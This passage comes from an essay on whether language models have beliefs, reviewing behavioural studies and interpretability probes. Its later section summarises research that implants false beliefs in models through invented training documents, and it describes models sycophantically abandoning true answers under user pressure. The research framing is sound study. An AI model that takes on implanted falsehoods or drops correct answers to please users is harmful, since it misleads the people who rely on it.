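A model could answer without understanding by looking up stored replies, as Block's machine does. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't literally work like that. They memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, which means they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. Interpolation works only for questions that are similar enough to familiar ones.

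Grzankowski and colleagues note that changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not make it different enough for this explanation to fail, and that nobody has a clear account of how different a question has to be. They add that people also rely heavily on what they have seen before, even when being creative.

However, models have now answered questions that nobody had answered before. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted this by using algebraic number theory to construct sets of points in which the number of such pairs is n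 to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. ε is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

The model can't have looked up this answer or copied it from a person, because nobody had it. The result is also evidence that the model understood, in the ordinary sense, Erdős's question, since its output does answer it. The evidence would be weaker if people or a separate program had picked out the one success from a great many failures.

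But a new answer doesn't always require understanding. A program that finds the largest known prime number gives an answer that nobody had before, but nobody thinks it understands the question. It applies a test that its programmers chose, and it can't do anything else. It's much less plausible that a system is just applying a test like this if it can also write a sonnet, plan a journey and find a fault in someone's accounts. So in judging whether a model understands, it matters how varied its new answers are, as well as how new.

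Block describes another machine, which could answer questions nobody had thought of. It calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would say in any situation. Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles rather than, say, doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than his look-up machine, because no programmer has thought of the answers in advance. But anyone who agrees with Block about it, or with Searle about programs in general, will expect the right program to give the same answers to new questions whether or not it understands.

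We can add this to the earlier calculation. The chance of a good answer without understanding is an average over the different ways in which a model might produce one. Imagine a sceptic who thinks that, if a model doesn't understand, there is a 50 per cent chance that it only looks up stored replies, a 40 per cent chance that it relies on superficial patterns, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a general ability that falls short of understanding. She then gives it a new question that anyone who understood would probably get right. Looking up stored replies gives it no chance of success, superficial patterns give it perhaps a 5 per cent chance, and the general ability gives it a 95 per cent chance. So

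p = 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.115.

If she began with a 10 per cent probability that the model understands, a correct answer should raise it to about 48 per cent. Her remaining doubt is almost entirely that the model may have a general ability without understanding. A follower of Searle would have expected that ability from the start. For him, p is 95 per cent even for new questions, so no answer will change his mind.

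The question about France is different because its answer appears in the training text many thousands of times. A model could get it right by looking it up, by relying on a superficial pattern or by understanding the question, so the answer "Paris" by itself is almost no evidence of which it did. A defender has to point to the model's success with less familiar questions, and then argue that it handles the familiar one in the same way.

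## Behavioural tests that go beyond single answers

Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France gives the same answer when the question is reworded, sticks to it when a stranger insists on Lyon, and relies on it when buying a train ticket to the capital. Researchers now test language models for similar patterns, with mixed results.

### Sixteen prompts about the same patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a model's answers fit its choices. They ask whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict how it will respond to many different prompts about the same case. Their nine models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model received 500 cases of each of three kinds:

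- The profile of someone from an American health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease.
- Part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. A particular player may be one.
- The description of a social science experiment with two conditions, A and B. The average result may have been higher in A.

Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely it was that, say, the patient had the disease. The model had to reply with a number between 0 and 1, one of five ranges, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the probability threshold for the decision to the model, and the other 12 set it in one of three ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least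 20 per cent. It might instead offer a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, or say that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

These three instructions are equivalent. If the probability of disease is p, the expected value of the bet is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.2. Smolin and Wilder used each kind of instruction at four levels, corresponding to thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

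### From a degree of belief to a choice

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model's responses to a case all depend on one hidden number z, between 0 and 1. If prompt j asks for a yes-or-no decision, the probability that the model says yes is given by

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The value of βⱼ determines how sharply the choice depends on z. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, so this is its tipping point for the prompt.

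Suppose β is 3 and α is 4.16 for the prompt with the 20 per cent threshold. The tipping point is then 0.2, which matches the threshold. The model would recommend screening 83 per cent of the time for a patient with z = 0.3, but only 8 per cent of the time for one with z = 0.1. With a larger β, it would come closer to always recommending screening above the tipping point and never below it. For prompts that request a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's replies scatter around z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale.

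Requiring β to be positive stops the method from being trivial. A single number with enough digits could encode any set of 16 responses if the decoding formula could be arbitrarily complicated. Smolin and Wilder allow only simple formulas in which a higher z always makes yes more likely, so a model with no consistent view of its cases would fail the test. They also tried two hidden numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

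### What the hidden number predicted

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas from four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers. Their main measure is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. A higher z still made these models more likely to say yes, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

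The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three kinds of instruction and tested it on the third, then did the same with the three kinds of case, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly. So someone who had studied how such a model screens patients, and had inferred its z from its other decisions about the game, could predict which bets about werewolves it would accept. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

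For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses together. If chance is 0.5 and the other responses together scored 0.90, the stated probability would score at least 0.86. This supports the common practice of asking a capable model how likely something is and treating its reply as a measure of its confidence. The strongest model's tipping points were also close to the ones in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models also have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities.

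One objection is that the hidden number only reflects the facts of the case. Anything that responds to medical evidence will give higher answers on all 16 prompts for a 75-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure. A spreadsheet that calculates a risk score and compares it with a threshold would make the screening decisions perfectly, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. But the spreadsheet couldn't also interpret an argument among werewolves, or work out that a bet and a threshold call for the same decision. The models' success over such a range of tasks weakens the comparison, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

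In another experiment that bears on this objection, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases of each kind. For each case, a model produced five separate pieces of reasoning and stated a probability five times after each, which makes 750 answers per model for each kind of case. The piece of reasoning that an answer followed typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. It wouldn't have mattered if the answers depended only on the facts of the case. In a larger version with all 16 prompts, responses that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than they predicted responses that followed a different piece.

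So the number reflects what the model has concluded as well as the evidence it received. This is weaker support for belief than it may seem, because the reasoning stays in the conversation and the model can use it in every later answer, as a person might consult her notes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the belief belongs to the model or to the conversation.

The capital of France would be a poor subject for this method because z would be close to 1 every time. Researchers could instead ask the model for probabilities, bets and travel plans involving 500 cities, including the capitals of little-known provinces.

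### Bets that contradict stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. It tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three experiments.

In the first, a model gave its confidence that some future event would happen and then bet on it at the odds of a forecasting site. No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check couldn't detect the common mistake of backing whichever outcome seems likelier, regardless of the price. For example, a model that thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should bet against it if the market puts it at 80 per cent, but a careless bettor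 would bet on it. Neither side of a fair coin is likelier, so some of the mismatch may still come from bad betting.

In the second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to search more and back down more readily when they were less confident, but both tendencies were only moderate. For some combinations of model and measure, confidence was almost unrelated to searching. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models gave informative estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake made it better to decline.

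Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly true. The ways of measuring confidence may be faulty, or the models may have no fixed level of confidence that guides their actions. The first explanation has some support because the three measures they used gave different results. A model's bets also usually stayed on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed how it should value money, so something fairly stable was guiding the bets, even if it wasn't the model's stated confidence.

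Smolin and Wilder's results differ from those of Pal and colleagues partly because Smolin and Wilder tested some newer and more capable models. The two studies also use different standards. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one, whereas Smolin and Wilder's main analysis gives each prompt its own tipping point, so a model that always demands better odds than it should can still count as coherent. That seems fair in a test for belief, because a cautious gambler who turns down good bets still has beliefs about the horses.

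### Do beliefs have to obey the laws of probability?

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compare several ways of having a model update its probabilities when it receives new evidence, and measure how far each departs from Bayes's theorem. Some methods came close to the theorem, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities misrepresent the world.

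A doctor might be in a similar position. If she badly underestimates how often healthy people test positive, applying Bayes's theorem to her figures will make her far too confident that a patient is ill. She may do better if she trusts a habit of discounting positive tests. Her habit is inconsistent with her figures, but she still has beliefs about her patients.

Models also break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found frequent violations when the probabilities came from different conversations, though stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. Coherence is easier within a dialogue because the model's input includes its earlier answers.

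Full coherence is too much to demand, since people don't achieve it either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a proper probability distribution. Incoherence is more serious when a model gives very different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence, depending only on the wording. There may then be no good answer to how strongly the model believes the event will happen.

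### When a user keeps insisting

A belief should also survive some pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether models have beliefs so central that the models will hold on to them even when they can't answer an argument against them. They chose five statements: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They consider the last one the least central, because fewer other beliefs depend on it.

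In each conversation, the model began by rejecting a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The user then put pressure on it without offering any evidence for the claim, for example by appealing to trust, raising general doubts about whether a model can know anything, or using the model's own concessions against it. Sokol and colleagues counted the model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement. They did not count it as giving way if it admitted some uncertainty but still affirmed the truth.

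All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did better. Some rejected the appeals to trust and pointed out what the user was trying to do. But Sokol and colleagues got all eight to give way too, mostly with general sceptical arguments and criticism of how the model argued.

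These results show that models can give way, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted even one failure, and they don't report how many models accepted the false claim and how many only suspended judgement. They are also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way or always continued for 20 turns. They conclude only that the models didn't always protect these five commitments, not that the models have no core beliefs.

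Sokol and colleagues predict that people would more often keep the belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, but they didn't test any people. They add that no model did this at the point where it gave up its commitment. That is true almost by definition, because a model that kept its commitment wouldn't have counted as giving it up.

A model that suspends judgement under pressure may also have changed only what it says. A philosophy student may agree in a seminar that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and still notice an hour later that a shop has given her the wrong change. One could test this by asking the model, in the same conversation, to add up a bill or book a flight to the Spanish capital. A correct total and a ticket to Madrid would suggest that the model was only going along with the user. GPT-4o went on to describe how day and night would work on a flat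 Earth, but someone merely supposing that the Earth is flat could do the same.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

G. E. Moore pointed out that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, yet it would be absurd to assert. The usual explanation of Moore's paradox is that when we assert something, we present ourselves as believing it. If so, a person who sincerely answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France presents herself as believing that Paris is the capital.

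Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 small and medium-sized open models notice the absurdity. The models read that someone had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether this made sense. Overall, they accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, which is also how people rank them.

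The models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. They were generally no more willing to accept the sentence when Zheng and colleagues reworded it, but they accepted it much more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. This is the right pattern, because someone who reads a sentence aloud doesn't vouch for it.

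Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a particular sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still feels that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would simply say it wasn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when the same models interpreted that kind of sentence, they counted this situation as a possible explanation for it.

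The models' written reasoning suggests another source for their judgements. In 70 per cent of responses to the sentence without context, the models reasoned from a general rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, to the conclusion that the sentence made no sense. Many responses mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

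Applying a recalled rule can still take some understanding, and here the models mostly avoided using the rule where it didn't apply. The larger difficulty is that the experiment concerns Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. Other research on how models handle talk of belief has the same limit. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), for example, test whether models can tell belief from knowledge and fact, which leaves open whether the models believe anything. Failing such a test wouldn't rule out beliefs, since a toddler can believe there are biscuits in the tin without being able to explain what a belief is.

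A more direct test would be to examine what models say about themselves. A chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France, and then says that it has no beliefs, comes close to producing one of Moore's sentences. But its developers may have trained it to deny having beliefs, so the denial is weak evidence about whether it has any.

### Rejecting one's own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models often misapply concepts that they have defined correctly, also tested whether the mistakes fit together. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. The table sets how often the models contradicted themselves beside how often they failed to produce suitable examples in the earlier test. (Mancoridis and colleagues report contradictions on a scale where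 1 is chance, so the percentages here are half their scores, rounded.)

| Model | Failed to produce a suitable example | Contradicted itself about its own example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 43% | 10% |
| Claude-3.5 | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 41% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62% | 7% |

DeepSeek-R1 made many mistakes but hardly ever contradicted itself. It may have accepted its own bad examples, like someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. That would look like a false belief about the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, which looks more like having no settled view. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier test imposed extra conditions that made the examples harder to produce.

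In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades were wrong. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong when grading it.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time, so current models may not do as badly as GPT-4o.

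### From failing a test to lacking a belief

Failures like these don't prove that a model lacks belief or understanding, because believers often fail to act on what they believe. Critics sometimes argue that if a model believed Madrid was the capital of Spain, it would keep saying so under pressure, so a model that changes its answer doesn't believe it. This assumes that believers always act on their beliefs. But Kate knew when the queen died and couldn't recall the date in her exam. English speakers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", which is grammatical, and nobody concludes that they don't know English.

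The distinction between competence and performance applies to models too, though different things limit their performance. A model may have to answer in one word when it needs to reason first. It may receive a word as one or two tokens and so have trouble counting the letters. Its training may have rewarded agreeing with users, so it could agree with a user that the capital of Spain is Barcelona and still have the information that it is Madrid.

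Defenders can also reply that people fail in odd ways. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's choices change with the framing of a problem, that their actions contradict their stated beliefs, and that their probability judgements break the rules of probability. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence, but a weaker one to someone who says that models fail in different ways, or in circumstances where people would succeed. To answer that objection, researchers have to give people and models the same tests. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which written reasoning made models more like people in how they weigh evidence and turn beliefs into choices, though a gap remained in how they gather information.

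### Could any behaviour count against belief?

A defender can abuse these replies by treating every success as a sign of competence and every failure as a slip in performance. Nothing a model does could then show that it lacks a belief.

However, a defender who excuses failures in this way also weakens the evidence from passes. Suppose that a model with the belief would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it 60 per cent. Passing then multiplies the odds that the model has the belief by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and failing multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. To excuse failures, the defender has to say that models with the belief often fail for other reasons, which means lowering the figure of 95 per cent. If she lowers it to 60, neither passing nor failing changes the odds.

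She can avoid this if the excuse applies only in particular circumstances. We accept that panic made Kate forget the date because we expect her to remember it once she calms down. An excuse for a model should likewise let us predict what the model will do once the obstacle is gone. When Pal and colleagues asked some of their models to add a confidence estimate to each answer, the models became noticeably more consistent, by one measure, about which answers they defended. This suggests that they could do more than their earlier behaviour showed.

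*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a failure that one could investigate in the same way. Models played twenty questions, in which they had to choose something secretly and answer yes or no to the user's guesses, but their choice seemed to change during the game. A defender might say that the models only lacked somewhere to record it. If so, they should play properly once they can keep a private note. If they still changed their answers with the note in front of them, the defender would need a different excuse, and each new excuse that fails makes it more likely that the models lack the ability.

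Sceptics, too, should be able to say in advance which successes would change their minds. If they attribute every success to superficial patterns and treat every failure as revealing the truth about the model, no evidence could count against their view.

Imagine two assistants. One says that the capital of France is Lyon after a user spends 20 turns appealing to its friendship, but it says "Paris" in every new conversation and always books official visits there. Its training to please users would explain the lapse, and the rest of its behaviour fits a belief that Paris is the capital. The other always says "Paris" when asked, but it books about half of its official visits in Lyon, even when no one pressures it. If clearer instructions and more time to reason don't change this, its answers are poor evidence that it believes what it says.

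## What evidence from inside the model adds

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof 14 times. He knew no arithmetic and was reacting to cues that his handler and the crowd gave unintentionally, but a horse that could multiply would also have tapped 14 times. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses Hans to make the same point that Block made with his look-up machine, that it matters how an answer came about.

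A questioner who didn't know the answer could expose Hans, because Hans had no cue to react to. A question that would expose a language model is harder to devise, because nobody can keep track of everything in its training text. Grzankowski adds that biology gives us some idea of what produces the behaviour of a child or a crow, but we have no such guide for a language model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can read every number inside a language model, change any of them, and run the same question again from the same starting point. Researchers cannot do this with a person, which gives them an advantage when they study models.

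### How a probe works

The numbers that a network computes as it processes a text are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use probes to find out whether a model's activations differ between true and false sentences. They give the model a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record the activations at the final full stop, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main example, this gives 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. They subtract the average activations at a layer, which leaves a list h, and the probe computes

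P(true | h) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … is a weighted sum of the activations, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w until the probe gives high probabilities to sentences the researchers labelled true and low probabilities to those labelled false. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences themselves.

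Suppose there were only two activations and training had produced the weights (2, −1). If "Paris is in France" gives the activations (1.5, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. If "Paris is in Australia" gives (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. We can picture each sentence as a point on a sheet of paper and the weights as an arrow. The further a point lies in the direction of the arrow, the higher the probe's probability that the sentence is true. Researchers call the arrow a truth direction.

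### Truth, or something that resembles it

A probe can succeed by detecting a feature that only correlates with truth in its training sentences. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their test sentences, none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even though the probes' training had included some other negated sentences.

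Poulis and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences without "not" is almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, such a probe labels nearly all true negated sentences false and nearly all false ones true. A likely reason is that these layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, which is the same for the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, a probe trained on the plain sentences also works for the negated ones. So the earlier failures don't show that models have no internal mark of truth, though probes in the same study generalised much less well to sentences that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.

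Researchers can also check whether a classifier does as well from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that on most of the standard sets of true and false sentences, such a classifier can't do much better than chance. In one test, researchers trained probes on sentences about cities and tested them on negated sentences about what Spanish words mean. The probes were right 96 per cent of the time for one Llama-2 model and 99 per cent for a larger one, compared with 50 per cent for a classifier using only the wording. Probes did badly in other transfers. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the probe for the smaller model was right about only 7 per cent of statements that one number is smaller than another, and the probe for the larger model was right about 55 per cent.

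### Finding out whether the model uses the information

Even a perfect probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a climate simulation from which an expert could work out where the jet streams are, although nothing in the program represents a jet stream. Similarly, a probe might recover whether a sentence is true from a network's activations even if that information has no effect on what the network does next.

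Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and checking how the model's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner describe studies that erased information about whether a subject was singular or plural. The models became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that they had been using the information.

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more opposing discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small network to continue lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it nearly always produced legal moves, even in games with an opening it had not seen in training. Probes could read the state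 of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. The network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which shows that it used its record of the board to choose moves. Later work suggests that the network relies less on this record near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and simpler rules may be enough.

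### Four requirements for a belief

A record of an Othello board is a long way from a belief about France. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on matters where the model ought to be right, the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
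- Coherence: the marks fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state marks truth across different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. This still allows for false beliefs, but researchers have to start with settled questions, where they know which answers to look for, and can use the method to find mistaken beliefs later. However, true statements about settled questions are usually also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of these properties a probe has found. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because sentences that are true in a consistent story fit together as well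 as sentences that are true in reality.

To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. In their example, researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing the claim as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that state. Researchers could shift the state for "Paris is the capital of France" in the same way and check whether an agent still books a room in Paris when someone asks for a meeting in the French capital.

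Truth directions do fairly well on accuracy and coherence, at least for simple facts in the right layers. The other two requirements are harder to meet. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others, which looks like uniformity. But if the same direction marks both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, it doesn't separate what the model takes to be real from what it takes to be true in a novel. Shanahan's example of Neil Armstrong and Frodo depends on that distinction. Something else in the activations may provide it, since Ying and colleagues also found directions that work for only one kind of truth.

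The same study tested whether the model uses these directions by pushing its activations along them. Pushing along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So the evidence of use is weakest for the general direction, even though it best meets the requirement of uniformity.

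This counts against a single mark of truth used across the whole model, but less against the idea that the model believes Paris is the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience, because a state that changes its form with every subject is hard for researchers to find. They accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. A belief about Paris should guide the model's output about France, but it needn't have the same internal form as a belief about prime numbers.

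### Information that a model doesn't state

If a state can carry information without guiding the output, a model may contain facts that it gets wrong when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge, and says a model has it when some function of its internal states ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. For example, a model might be more likely to write "Sydney" than "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, even though a probe on its activations scores "Canberra" higher. Across three models, the internal method found more knowledge than any external one, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent, equivalent to scoring 84 instead of 60.

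The word "knowledge" overstates the result, which shows that the models contain information in the way that snow contains information about the animals that crossed it. By definition, the models' outputs reflect this information less well than they could. If nothing the model ever does depends on Canberra's higher score, that score doesn't meet the requirement of use. It would be more like Kate's memory of the date of the queen's death if the model gave the right answer once it had time to reason, or booked flights to Canberra for someone who wanted to visit the Australian parliament.

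A model may also give a wrong answer to please a user. Ying and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after adding that the user was an expert (with a doctorate in mathematics, for example) and favoured a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths could barely distinguish replies in which the model switched to the user's answer from those in which it kept its original one. Probes trained on such cases could tell them apart, so the model's activations do differ when it switches. The probes trained on ordinary truths had done better on versions that had not yet had conversational training, which suggests that this training changes how a model represents the answers it gives to please people.

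A probe could help to decide whether a model that gives up "Madrid" under pressure has changed its belief or only its answer, but this evidence isn't independent of behaviour. Ying and colleagues labelled their examples by treating the answer a model gave without pressure as what it really believed. Someone who doubts that this answer expressed a belief will have the same doubt about what the probe detects.

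### Training a model to believe something false

A different approach is to give a model a new "fact" and follow its effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used three methods to implant falsehoods, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They stated the falsehood in the model's instructions, edited particular weights, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true.

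Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would use the falsehoods when asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Editing the weights worked badly, but both the instructions and the documents led the model to use most of the falsehoods. The researchers also challenged the model by telling it that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and that it should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue with it for four turns. The model that had only received instructions often gave up the falsehood, while the one trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate test, longer reasoning made little difference either.

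*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect with fewer resources, by training a model to treat any facts in a marked part of its instructions as true. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the model still backed down when users argued with it.

The documents were less effective with absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. Yet it could identify the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text. It is hard to say whether such a model believes the law, for the same reason that it is hard to say what Juliet believes about her athletes.

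Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes generally classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But they did the same for falsehoods given only in instructions, even though the model soon abandoned those. So these probes seem to track what is true according to the conversation, as the general direction in Ying's study tracks what is true according to a novel, and they don't distinguish between the model accepting a claim and going along with it.

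A stricter probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones about recent events. They warn that detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

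These experiments are better evidence of belief than a list of correct answers, because the researchers changed the documents about cakes that the model was trained on, and this affected how it did tasks very unlike those documents. One could also train a model on documents in which the French government has moved to Lyon, and then ask it to arrange a meeting in the French capital. If it booked a room in Lyon, something it had learned as a statement of fact would be guiding its actions.

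### A network that adds by turning a dial

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has understanding of the state of the world if it links such features into facts, or keeps track of changes, as the Othello network does. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

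Their main example of a rule is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too.

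By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k determines how fast the dial turns, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To combine two angles, it uses rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't have to subtract 113 from sums that are too large, because the cosine is the same after any number of full turns.

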